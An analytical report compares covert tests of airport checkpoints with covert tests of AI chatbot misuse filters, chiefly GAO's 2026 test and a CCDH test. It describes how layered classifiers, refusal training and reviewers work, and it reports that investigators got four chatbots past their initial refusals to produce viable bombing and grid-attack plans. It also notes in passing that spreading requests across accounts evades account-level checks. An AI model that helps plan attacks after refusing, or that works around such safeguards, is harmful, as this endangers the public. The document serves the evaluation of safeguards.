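# What covert screening tests reveal about layered human and AI misuse filters

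## What a layered misuse filter is and what a covert test of one measures

A misuse filter is everything a service does, by machine and by hand, to stop the few people who would use it to cause harm. An airport's filter consists of scanners, X-ray machines and officers. An AI chatbot company's filter consists of classifiers (models that score a message as harmful or harmless), account bans and human reviewers. Each of these is a layer. Services use several layers because every layer fails some of the time, and the next one may stop a person the last one missed.

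A covert test sends undercover testers through the filter as ordinary passengers or users, without telling the staff on duty, and counts how many get past. In 2015 testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to press reports. In spring 2026 testers from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tried, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November. How much one can conclude from such counts depends a good deal on which layers the testers met.

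### One passenger and one request

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs or oversees screening at nearly 440 US airports. About 660 million passengers and 2 billion bags went through it in fiscal year 2014, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016). Suppose one of those passengers has a prohibited object on her body. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes how she would be screened. An officer checks her identification and boarding pass and directs her to expedited, standard or enhanced screening, depending on whether TSA has matched her to a government list. In the standard lane, she walks through a metal detector or a body scanner while her bag goes through an X-ray machine. If a machine raises an alarm, officers must resolve it and may pat her down, swab for traces of explosives or run a chemical test. If there is no alarm, she usually collects her bag and goes to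 her gate.

So the object can get past if the scanner doesn't alarm, or if it does and the officer's search finds nothing. Each counts as one failure in the tally, but they need different repairs. Without an alarm, the officer's skill at pat-downs makes no difference. Bags are screened differently. An officer looks at the X-ray image of every carry-on bag, whether or not there is an alarm, while for checked bags a machine measures the contents and raises the alarm by itself. TSA's test scenarios therefore treat objects carried on the person, in a carry-on bag and in checked baggage separately.

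*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the layers that a hypothetical but fairly typical developer would use to stop a chatbot from helping someone with an attack. Identity checks make it hard to open a new account after a ban. An input classifier scores every request, rejects the harmful ones and logs them. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests that get past this classifier. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier scores the request and answer together and can block the answer. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. If the logged incidents are serious enough, a human reviews them and reports the user to the authorities.

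Real services follow this outline with variations. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys how the large companies screen their traffic, reports that OpenAI uses two filters for biological topics on its GPT-5 thinking models. A fast classifier identifies the subject, and then a slower reasoning model decides whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also involves people earlier than in the hypothetical case. According to the company's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers assess each flagged account or conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and either dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate. A ban can extend to the same person's other accounts, and the person can appeal. A small subset of cases goes on to a deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.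 A tester needs to know which arrangement a service uses, because an automatic ban provides no evidence about the human reviewers.

| | Airport checkpoint | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Officer checks ID and boarding pass | Account sign-up, sometimes an identity check |
| Automatic layers | Metal detector, body scanner, explosives detection for checked bags | Input classifier, refusal training, output classifier |
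| Human layers | Officer reads X-ray images, pats down, searches bags | Reviewer reads flagged conversations and account history |
| What brings the human in | An alarm; for carry-on bags, every image | A flag |
| When the human looks | Before boarding | Usually after the exchange |
| Outcome | Passage or no passage | Blocked answer, warning, suspension, ban, report to police |

An officer who finds the object has stopped the attack, but a reviewer who reads a conversation an hour later may have stopped only the next request. Testers of an AI service therefore have to decide beforehand whether a ban that follows a harmful answer counts as a catch.

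Each layer also handles far fewer cases than the one before it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026 for breaches of any of its policies, including its rules on which regions it serves. Users filed 398,000 appeals in those months and won 42,000 of them. The last layer is referral to law enforcement, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) puts OpenAI's total for that quarter at just over 200. The figures come from different companies, so dividing one by the other would be misleading, but the last layer clearly handles very few cases.

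### Hits, misses and the decision threshold

Four terms describe how well any layer does its job. Take an invented layer that handles 10,000 items, of which 20 are real threats:

| | Layer flags it | Layer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 16 (hits) | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless item | 499 (false alarms) | 9,481 | 9,980 |

The hit rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the miss rate is the other 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the layer flags, here 499 out of 9,980, or 5%. Prevalence is the share of real threats among the items a layer sees, here 0.2%. Because threats are rare, even a 5% false alarm rate means that only 16 of the 515 flagged items are real threats, about one in 32.

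Prevalence changes along the chain. If those 515 items go to a human reviewer, that reviewer works at a prevalence of about 3%, some fifteen times higher than the first layer did. The four missed threats are not in the pile, and no reviewer, however good, can recover them. (This holds for layers that look only at what an earlier layer flagged. An output classifier that scores every answer gets a fresh look at everything the input classifier let through.)

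A covert test fills in only the top row of the table, the hit rate and the miss rate. It can't measure false alarms because every tester carries a real or simulated threat. A checkpoint that strip-searched every passenger would do very well in a covert test but would be unusable. The failure rate should therefore be reported with a false alarm figure from ordinary traffic. Anthropic reported both when it evaluated a pair of input and output classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. According to *Exstill*, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals on the company's real chatbot traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

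Whether a threat ends up as a hit or a miss depends partly on the reviewer's decision threshold. Reviewers rarely know that something is a threat, so they act when their suspicion passes a certain level, which is the threshold. Psychologists usually model this with two overlapping bell curves of suspicion, one for harmless items and one centered higher for threats, with the threshold as a vertical line across both. A reviewer can move the threshold without getting better or worse at telling threats from harmless items. In the invented example above, the reviewer catches 16 of the 20 threats and produces 499 false alarms. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 18 threats would produce about 1,140 false alarms, and raising it enough to leave only about 130 false alarms would reduce the number of threats caught to 12.

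Training, a sharper image or more context can improve discrimination by moving the two curves further apart, which can lower both kinds of error at once. The standard measure of discrimination is the distance between the curves in units of their spread, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. The invented layer has a d′ of about 2.5. At a d′ of 3, it could catch 18 threats with about 430 false alarms, which is more threats and fewer false alarms than the original. A lower miss rate after retraining therefore doesn't show by itself that discrimination has improved. The officers may have become better at telling threats from harmless items, or they may just be stopping more people.

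OpenAI has publicly lowered its threshold for referring accounts to the police. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers looked at it. The company banned the account but did not go to the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. The account belonged to the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had since made its referral criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today. She also wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, which might also improve discrimination between dangerous and harmless users. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the threshold and discrimination have each changed. Rijo points out that OpenAI published its count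 of referrals without a baseline. Even with one, a rise could come from a looser rule, better judgement or an increase in the number of dangerous users.

Automated layers have thresholds too, and engineers can set them exactly. In the staged filter of *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a classifier that needs little compute decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a stage that needs more. Treating more cases as uncertain uses more compute and should lower the miss rate, but on four of the five datasets compared, the combined accuracy score barely changed between the two settings. Adding a different kind of evidence can help more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines a probe, a small detector that works on the model's internal activity, with classifiers that read the text. The probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers'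 scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than using text classifiers alone.

### Four kinds of test and the layers they reach

In a covert test at an airport, testers pose as passengers and try to take a threat item through one or more layers. TSA's managers tell the airport's security director and the local police beforehand, but not the officers at the screening lanes. Covert tests differ in what they cover. GAO found two TSA offices running them in 2019. One tested officers, procedures and equipment together, while the other tested only whether officers followed the procedures. A failure rate from the second office measures how officers performed and doesn't show whether the scanner works.

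A covert test of an AI service can in principle run through every layer up to the ban and the human reviewer, but it is hard to know which layers the test reached. GAO's testers set off several safeguards in 2026, including account suspension. Either a program or a person may suspend an account, and an outside tester gets the same notice either way. Only the company's own logs can show which it was. The final step, a report to the police, mostly stays untested because few testers want a real investigation opened on them.

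Announced red teaming is not secret, but it can test safeguards in more depth. Clymer and colleagues define a red team as people with a financial or other incentive to show a developer, safely, that they can evade its safeguards. (TSA staff also use "red team" for their inspectors' covert tests.) These testers often know far more than an attacker would. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave researchers at the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. This access allows a hard test of the classifiers and refusal training, but reveals little about the human reviewers, who may well know whose accounts they are looking at. Announced tests often leave out account bans too. In the main test that Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer switches bans off, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend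 less time looking for weaknesses. The developer tells testers when they would have lost the account and adds time to their score, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. The result is a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent, which is more informative than a pass rate if the developer hopes most attackers will give up.

A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that a tester runs through a model, counting refusals, and it costs less to run than either. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* used one that mixes high-risk biology questions with harmless ones, so its results fill in both rows of the table. The OpenAI model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones, which gives a miss rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of about 1%. The best models on the same list refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.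 A benchmark tests refusal training, and also the classifiers if the tester runs it through the full service. It doesn't test bans or reviewers, and nobody rephrases a question after a refusal.

Airports also use a method that tests the X-ray officer directly. TSA's X-ray displays can superimpose a fictional gun or explosive on the image of a passenger's real bag, and the officer is supposed to spot it and call for a search. Officers who find less than a target share in a month go to remedial training, according to GAO. The method works during ordinary shifts and needs no actors, so it can produce far more trials than a team of undercover testers. But it tests only one person at one screen, not the body scanner, the pat-down or the hand search. It doesn't test the X-ray machine either, because the software draws the threat and the machine doesn't have to capture a real one.

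The covert test is the only one of the four that puts a simulated attack through the working filter while the staff believe it is an ordinary day. Its failure rate is therefore the closest available measure of what the Department of Homeland Security calls vulnerability, which GAO describes as the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds. The department's definition of risk also includes how likely an attempt is and how much damage it would do, and a covert test measures neither. The failure rate is only a rough measure even of vulnerability, because the testers used items, routes and methods chosen for them, whereas a real attacker chooses his own, perhaps after watching how the filter responds. It is therefore unclear how much anyone can infer from the failure rate about the next real attack.

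## What covert tests at US airports found

The count of 67 failures in 70 attempts comes from a news story, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). The story attributed it to officials who knew the results of tests by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, an internal watchdog that audits TSA. The detailed results are secret, and the one-page public summary, *Covert Testing of the Transpiration [sic] Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2015), doesn't even give the number of tests. The count is probably about right, because the department didn't dispute it in its statement to ABC News, as printed, and the inspector general, John Roth, later called the results "disappointing and troubling".

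The story is less reliable on the details. It reported tests at dozens of busy airports, but Roth (2015) gave the number as eight in *TSA*, his testimony to a House committee that November. The eight differed in size, some used private screeners instead of TSA's own, and Roth said the results were consistent across all of them. The story also ran in June, more than three months before the final report, so the count may have been preliminary. The sample of 70 attempts is also small. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 88% to 99%.

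Accounts also differ on who the testers were, and this difference matters more. ABC News called them red teams who set out to beat the system, and quoted John Pistole, a former head of TSA, who had described such testers as "super terrorists" with exact knowledge of the agency's protocols. But Pistole was speaking in 2013, when TSA was defending the results of its own weekly red-team tests. According to Roth, the testers for the 2015 report were auditors from his office with no special knowledge or training. If so, the testers' skill can't explain the failure rate.

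Untrained testers may still have had an informed plan. The DHS Office of Inspector General based the protocols for its 2003 tests on TSA's security directives and operating procedures, and a government laboratory supplied some of the test items, according to its *Audit of Passenger and Baggage Screening Procedures At Domestic Airports* (2004). It isn't public whether its auditors prepared the same way in 2015.

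### What failed in 2015

Roth blamed technology, procedures and human error, and said his auditors had found "layers of security simply missing". He did not break the failures down by cause. According to the public summary, the auditors set out to test the body scanner, the software that draws a box on a generic outline of a body where the scanner detects something odd, and the officers who have to find out what it is. Nobody without access to the classified report can tell whether most of the 67 failures happened because the scanner didn't detect the item or because an officer searched and didn't find it.

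Officers can also fail because procedures require them to hurry. Peter Neffenger, who took over TSA that summer, testified alongside Roth. The blog emptywheel interpreted his testimony as showing that the agency had put the speed of the line ahead of security as passenger numbers grew.

ABC News described one of the 2015 tests. A metal detector alarmed and officers stopped the tester and patted him down, but they missed the simulated explosive he was carrying. If officers find only half of the objects they search for, the checkpoint will have a 50% failure rate even with a detector that never misses.

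In the 2003 tests, too, officers sometimes failed to resolve metal detector alarms properly. The inspector general's office suggested then that TSA could follow up with an X-ray body scanner, which it considered more effective than a pat-down. That might help, but an officer would still have to interpret the image. It is also unclear how many of the 2015 failures followed an alarm, since the one reported case shows only that this happens.

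### The 2017 tests

The evidence for the 2017 figure is much weaker. A source who knew the classified report told ABC News that officers, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) recounts that when ABC News asked whether the rate was 80%, the source answered, "You are in the ballpark." The journalists therefore supplied the 80% figure, and the source agreed only that it was close. IFSEC Global, a trade publication, reported more than 70%. A failure rate somewhere between the low 70s and the high 80s could fit all of these statements.

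The official summary, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), again names officers, equipment and procedures together and gives no rate. *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* (Bumgardner, 2019), testimony by a senior official of the same office, put the number of airports at 20.

The two failure rates are weak evidence that TSA improved between the tests. ABC's source thought it had, which is plausible because the agency had opened a training academy in the meantime. But the tests took place at different airports and had different stated purposes. The 2015 summary mentions only the body scanner and its software, while the 2017 summary covers checkpoint equipment in general. If the 2017 testers carried more objects that the equipment detects well, the failure rate would fall even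 if officers did no better. The number of attempts in 2017 also isn't public.

Bumgardner said that the office's findings since 2014 had been consistent with TSA's internal tests. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that Roth told a House subcommittee that the failures had surprised neither his office nor TSA. Outsiders can't check whether the results match, because GAO had to leave the results of TSA's tests out of its public 2019 report. A match would also be limited corroboration, because TSA had found deficiencies in its covert testing process in 2015, as HSToday reported.

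### Two decades of audits without a rate

The two famous tests are part of a long series. Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, counted eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. His office also tested the doors and gates to secure areas. The table lists the main tests by year of report.

| Report | What the auditors tested | Findings made public |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Checkpoints and checked bags | Failures of training, equipment, procedures and supervision |
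| 2005 | Screening at 15 airports | No improvement on the 2003 tests |
| 2008 | Checkpoints and checked bags at 8 airports | Six recommendations |
| 2011 | An earlier generation of body scanners | Significant vulnerabilities |
| 2012 | Access to secure areas | Significant vulnerabilities |
| 2014 | Checked bags | Human and technical failures; no improvement since 2009 |
| 2015 | Checkpoints at 8 airports | Failures of technology, procedures and people |
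| 2017 | Checkpoints at 20 airports | Failures of technology, procedures and people |
| 2019 | Access to secure areas at 9 airports | Human and procedural failures |
| 2022 | Checked bags | Failures of technology, procedures and people |

A classified test of checkpoints in 2025 again found serious vulnerabilities, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*.

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Airport Passenger and Checked Baggage Screening Performance* (2008) gives the clearest account of how the auditors scored an attempt. In each checkpoint test, one tester tried to carry one threat object through, on the body or in a carry-on bag. TSA passed if its staff identified the object and kept it out of the secure area beyond the checkpoint, and failed if they didn't detect it. The auditors chose some airports for their new screening equipment, so even the classified rate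 wouldn't be a national average.

The best evidence on whether screening improved over time is the office's own comparisons, because its auditors could see the classified rates for both periods being compared. In 2003 the auditors copied, as far as practicable, the checkpoint method that the Department of Transportation's inspector general had used in 2001 and 2002. They ran hundreds more tests at 15 airports between late November 2004 and early February 2005 and found no improvement on 2003, according to American City & County's *The Failures of Screeners*.

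AviationPros' *TSA Chief* reported that Richard Skinner, then the acting inspector general, concluded that significant improvement might not be possible without more new technology. From 2009 to 2014, TSA spent $540 million on screening equipment for checked bags and another $11 million on training, but the auditors still found no improvement. They also found that TSA had no process for working out why a machine had failed a test, and couldn't independently check whether its explosives detectors were working to the correct standard. The machines may have been inadequate, or they may have been good but set up improperly, and TSA couldn't tell which.

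Some members of Congress wanted to hand screening back to private companies instead. In 2005 John Mica, a Republican congressman who had read a classified GAO report, said that private screeners at five airports detected dangerous objects better than TSA's did. Ten years later Roth's auditors included airports with private screeners and found the same poor results there. The two tests may have differed too much to compare, but the later one gives little reason to think that switching to private screeners would fix the problem.

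### What the rates say about aviation security as a whole

TSA has answered these audits in much the same way for years. In its response to the 2008 report, it described passenger and baggage screening as one of 19 linked layers and pointed out that the auditors had tested only that one. By 2019 it counted 20 layers, including dogs and the air marshals who travel on some flights. Other layers can indeed stop attackers whom the checkpoint misses. If the checkpoint let 95% of attackers through and the other layers together stopped 80% of those, an attacker's chance of success would be 19% rather than 95%. But the 80% is a hypothetical figure, and TSA's published response contains no measured one.

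Roth rejected the argument, telling the House committee that it would be misleading to suggest that the tests didn't accurately reflect the effectiveness of aviation security as a whole. Part of his case was that planned layers may be missing in practice. His best-documented example comes from a separate audit, not the covert tests. TSA had been sending randomly chosen passengers to PreCheck, its expedited lanes, without assessing their risk. It planned to compensate with additional layers, but Roth's office found that these were often absent.

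Roth also doubted that intelligence and watch lists could make up for a weak checkpoint, because attackers are so often unknown beforehand. Of the 19 hijackers of September 11, 17 were unknown to the intelligence agencies. Some agencies knew of the man who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, but he wasn't on the no-fly list. Roth acknowledged that intelligence had stopped plots that screening couldn't have detected, including the 2006 plan to bring down transatlantic flights.

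Several of the other layers have also done badly in audits. TSA spent about $878 million from 2007 to 2012 on officers who watch passengers for signs of stress or deception. GAO reviewed more than 400 studies and concluded that these signs might not identify dangerous people. Bumgardner's office found vulnerabilities in what air marshals contribute on international flights. The access-control tests are perhaps the most damaging to TSA's argument, because a person who gets through a staff door can reach an aircraft without passing the checkpoint.

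Roth nevertheless claimed more than his tests could support. His auditors tested only the checkpoint. They didn't board a plane with an air marshal on it, and presumably none of them was on a watch list, so the tests couldn't show whether those layers would have caught them. The tests also left out other passengers, such as those who helped the crew stop Richard Reid when he tried to set off a bomb in his shoe. The tests do support a narrower claim, that someone unknown to the authorities who carried a similar object to a checkpoint in 2015 would very probably have got through it. TSA had conceded part of the point in 2008, when it wrote that earlier tests showed how a concerted effort could target any one layer. Such a person has already passed most of the 20 layers or is taking a route they don't cover, and the few that remain have no published hit rate.

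### Published rates from other screening

The best-documented miss rate in the United States comes from federal buildings, where about 13,000 contract guards screen visitors for the Federal Protective Service, which, like TSA, is part of the Department of Homeland Security. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that in 2024 investigators tried 27 times to bring in a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife, and guards missed the item 13 times. GAO warned that the 14 buildings it tested were not a representative sample. But it also analyzed nearly 500 covert tests that the service itself ran from 2020 to 2023, and guards missed the item in about half of them.

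The 48% failure rate at federal buildings and the 96% rate at airports aren't a fair comparison of the guards and TSA's officers, because a baton in a bag is probably much easier to find than whatever Roth's auditors carried. The federal building tests are more useful because GAO published the items, the attempts and the misses, so anyone can debate the results. Even so, the service's records didn't give specific causes for the failures that its managers could have acted on.

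European inspectors test airports too, and their results usually reach the public through leaks. At Cologne-Bonn in February 2016, staff caught the object in six of 12 covert attempts by EU inspectors. In another 12 attempts, staff knew a test was coming and caught three. *Cologne airport fails security, privatization blamed* (Schuster, 2016) said the rate had worsened with the warning, but 24 attempts are too few to show that. If warnings made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still turn up about 40% of the time. The more cautious conclusion is that the warning didn't obviously help, which makes it harder to blame the covert failures on inattention.

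Some published counts can't be turned into a rate because the number of attempts is missing. Wilson (2022) reported in *Guns and bombs smuggled into Dublin Airport* that seven prohibited items passed through security during a European audit. That would be a disaster if the auditors tried eight items, but quite a good result if they tried 200.

At Frankfurt in 2014, undercover EU inspectors reportedly got weapons or other dangerous items through security in half of their attempts. DW's *Major security lapses at Frankfurt Airport* (2014) took that rate from a newspaper's account of a confidential document. The German government did not confirm the rate, but it confirmed the substance of the report in a written answer to parliament, Deutscher Bundestag's *Qualität der Personenkontrolle auf Flughäfen* (2015), which acknowledged severe defects in the screening of staff and carry-on bags.

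Members of parliament had asked why the German authorities hadn't noticed. The government replied that its own quality controls, especially the test results, had shown no need for action, although the authorities had carried out more than 2,000 such controls at the airports under federal responsibility in 2014 alone. At Cologne-Bonn, the head of the security company said the EU result surprised him because his staff had done so well in police tests, The Local reported. By then the interior ministry had conceded that its quality controls hadn't been extensive or regular enough. That may be part of the explanation, but too few tests would make the results uncertain without necessarily making them flattering. The national tests were probably also easier than the EU's, or less of a surprise to the staff.

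## What covert tests of AI chatbots and online platforms found

GAO ran its covert test of AI chatbots in spring 2026 at the request of Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Investigators posing as ordinary users asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning an attack. All four refused at first, but in under 12 hours each had produced information that GAO judged good enough to act on. The agency released its report on November 18. It disclosed more about its method than the airport auditors did in 2015 or 2017, but withheld how the investigators got round the safeguards and which chatbot gave which responses.

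### How GAO set up and scored the test

GAO picked the four platforms because they were the most used as of April 2026. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled the four A to D. In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a businessman's summary of the report, Brinsa (2026) points out that readers cannot use the results to rank the companies or infer how a platform would have handled the other scenario.

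Random assignment was still useful because it kept the investigators from giving each platform the scenario it was likely to handle worst, which matters if companies guard some topics more closely than others. But with one test per platform, any difference between A and C could come from the product, the topic or luck.

The investigators used individual subscriber accounts and personas with limited knowledge of AI, according to Brinsa. They started on the free versions and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. A test ended when the platform produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours without any. All four tests ended in under 12 working hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The investigators may have known more about AI than their personas did, so a real beginner might need longer.

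Chatbot tests are harder to score than checkpoint tests because someone has to judge whether an answer is useful, not just whether an object reached the secure area. GAO counted information as viable if a person could probably carry out plans based on it. The investigators checked the answers through research, visited places the chatbots had suggested, and consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. They didn't build anything, and they couldn't verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

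These checks make it unlikely that the answers were worthless, an obvious concern with any test that counts answers as failures. They are weaker evidence that an attack would have succeeded. GAO's definition excludes that question because success also depends on factors such as traffic, weather and the police. Testers could make the scores more reliable by mixing deliberately useless plans in with the chatbots' output and seeing whether the experts reject them. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether experts rated an answer as dangerous because it was or because they were lenient.

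GAO concedes that the information wasn't new, but says that the platforms put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. Its summary mentions no comparison group that planned the same attacks without a chatbot, so the time saved is presumably an estimate. An airport checkpoint is the main barrier keeping weapons off a plane, whereas someone whom a chatbot refuses can still look for the same facts elsewhere. The damage from a chatbot's failure is therefore the time and skill it saves the attacker, and GAO measured only how long the work took with the chatbot's help.

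### Which layers the investigators met

GAO reports that its prompts triggered safeguards, such as denials, removal of information and account suspensions, on all four platforms. Its results table combines these three in a single question, so a "yes" for a platform doesn't show which layer responded.

According to Brinsa, all four platforms first responded with refusals. One company suspended the covert account, but only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible.

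The test therefore reached the layers that decide whether to answer a request. It is unclear whether the refusals came from the model's own training or from a classifier in front of it, because both can look the same to a user. The deletions may mean that two platforms rescanned the conversations overnight. If so, the rescans came too late to help, since anyone who had saved the text would still have it.

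One platform suspended an investigator's account. GAO's summary mentions no warnings or human reviewers, so it is unclear whether a person was involved. It also matters whether the suspension came before or after GAO contacted the company. GAO interviewed officials from all four companies, and a company that knows an account belongs to a federal investigator can close it without having detected any misuse.

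GAO's investigators stopped as soon as they had what they wanted, which gave the slower layers little chance to act. Reviewers at an AI company usually read a conversation after it has taken place, and by then there were no further requests to block. The company could only ban the user or call the police. A tester who wants to measure those layers should leave the account open for some weeks after the first success, log whatever happens to it, and then ask the company for its records.

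The human layers are the main reason to test in secret, because people may well behave differently when they know about a test. A classifier gives a message the same score either way, provided the company hasn't changed the settings for the tester's account. GAO's investigators went undercover, but unfortunately most of their evidence appears to be about layers that would have behaved much the same in an announced test.

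### What the companies replied

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, told GAO that they continually test and update their systems and have multiple layers of security to catch wrongdoing. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), they also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

The improvements are plausible, and seven months is a long time for these products, but only another test would show how much the improvements helped, as Brinsa also argues. GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them, and a company that has seen which requests succeeded can block those requests without getting better at stopping similar ones. A new test would need to repeat the old scenarios to check whether the requests that succeeded before are now blocked, and add new scenarios to check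 whether the filter as a whole has improved.

The companies' appeal to multiple layers is similar to what TSA has told its auditors since 2008. The companies have a slightly stronger case than TSA did, because GAO's investigators used the full public service and some of the later layers had an opportunity to act, as the account layer did on one platform. But the companies would need to show that a ban after the fact, or a report to the police, would have stopped the attack, and the test provides no evidence of that.

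OpenAI gave GAO the most specific reply that Brinsa reports. The company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and concluded that three of them (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO obtained viable information from ChatGPT, but the two findings can both be right.

Perhaps the three bad responses contained most of what the investigators needed. If so, the problem is an ordinary miss rate, which looks small only because OpenAI counted failures per response. If 0.9% of responses fail and the failures are independent, a user who collects 100 responses has about a 60% chance of getting at least one failure. Failures in a real conversation are surely not independent, since a user who gets one bad answer will ask for more like it, but the calculation shows that a low failure rate per response can still mean a high chance of failure over a long conversation.

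Alternatively, the useful information may have been spread over many responses that each complied with the policy. In that case, a better classifier for single messages would hardly help, and the company would need a layer that judges the whole conversation. OpenAI and GAO could find out which explanation is right by removing the three responses and asking the same experts whether what remains is still viable. The experiment would need few resources, and OpenAI would learn from it which layer to work on.

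### Whether the safeguards "failed"

*GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-written comparison of 11 outlets, found that their coverage of the GAO's tests differed in framing and naming but not on the facts. The summary of *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) says the guardrails "failed to prevent" the investigators from developing plans. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) says the investigators "could bypass" the safeguards. The summary of *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) says simply that the investigators got the chatbots to help.

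GAO wrote in its report that the prompts triggered the safeguards and that the investigators then circumvented them. But Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who presented the findings, said the safeguards "didn't work" and "failed", according to The Stochastic Parrot, though he added that this was a single test of each company.

The two descriptions are compatible because one is about layers and the other is about the filter. A layer that refuses a harmful request has worked, at least on that request. A filter that refuses ten times and helps the eleventh time has let the attacker through. The count of failures depends on which of these a tester scores, and on how long the tester waits before scoring. GAO's four tests can produce quite different results:

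| What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|
| The platform helps in response to the opening requests | 0 of 4 |
| The platform produces viable information within 24 working hours | 4 of 4 |
| It does so, and the company doesn't suspend the account afterwards | 3 of 4 |
| It does so, and the company neither suspends the account nor deletes anything afterwards | 1 of 4 |
| A single response breaks OpenAI's policy, by OpenAI's count (ChatGPT only) | 3 of 325 |

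The second row is the right one for GAO's question of whether someone could get usable help. It is also the closest to how airport auditors score, since they don't count it as a success when the metal detector alarms but the officers then miss the explosive. Walsh's blunter wording is fair on this point.

The written version is more useful to anyone repairing the filter. The safeguards reacted on all four platforms, so the companies already had a signal that something was wrong but let the conversation continue. This suggests that the repair is less about better detection than about using an early refusal as a reason to screen all of that user's later requests more strictly. How well this would work depends on how many harmless users also get refused.

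Walsh also told reporters that misuse of the technology "represents a growing risk to our nation". The test supports the claim that there is a risk, but showing that the risk is growing would take at least two comparable tests at different times, or a record of real attacks. Four tests are also too few to estimate a failure rate, and GAO acknowledged that its sample was too small for statistical conclusions.

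### Ten chatbots and testers posing as teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a larger test with CNN in November and December 2025. Its testers posed as 13-year-olds in Ireland and the United States who were planning violence. They tried nine scenarios on each of ten chatbots, with two prompts per scenario. Eight of the ten chatbots gave actionable help, according to the training company AI CERTs' article on the findings, *Chatbots and Dual-Use Threat Mitigation After Killer Apps Report*.

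The design comes to at least 180 prompts, or 18 per chatbot, which is enough to estimate roughly how often each chatbot helps. The count of eight leaves out most of that information. A chatbot that helps with only one prompt in ten has an 85% chance of helping at least once in 18 independent tries, so on average eight or nine of ten such chatbots would help at least once. If "eight of ten" means that eight chatbots each helped at least once, the result could come from a group that rarely helps or from one in which eight help every time. Anyone judging the chatbots should therefore use the rate for each one rather than the headline count.

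The failure rates in the two tests, 80% of chatbots in late 2025 and 100% in spring 2026, aren't directly comparable, because the Center's testers sent two prompts per scenario while GAO's investigators could keep trying for up to 24 working hours. The Center's test is closer to what an impulsive or curious teenager might do, and GAO's to what a determined adult might do. A filter could do well against the teenager and badly against the adult. If anything, a high failure rate after two prompts is more worrying than the same rate after hours of trying, because far more people will send two prompts.

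The persona matters too. If a tester tells the chatbot that he is 13, the service has an additional reason to refuse, and a failure is harder to excuse. How the testers divided the prompts between accounts also matters. Eighteen violent requests from one account should be more than enough to trigger any account-level layer, but if the requests are spread across nine new accounts, that layer has almost no pattern to detect, and the test measures little more than refusals.

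A campaign group also has an interest in a bad result, much as the companies have an interest in a good one. For that reason, at least an independent expert should see the full list of prompts and the rule for scoring an answer as helpful. The group's interest doesn't justify dismissing the finding, since testers who want to find weaknesses tend to look harder for them. The strongest feature of GAO's test is its use of a bomb squad commander and checks on the ground, and counting answers as "actionable" without something similar leaves more room for argument.

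### How the chatbot tests compare with the airport tests

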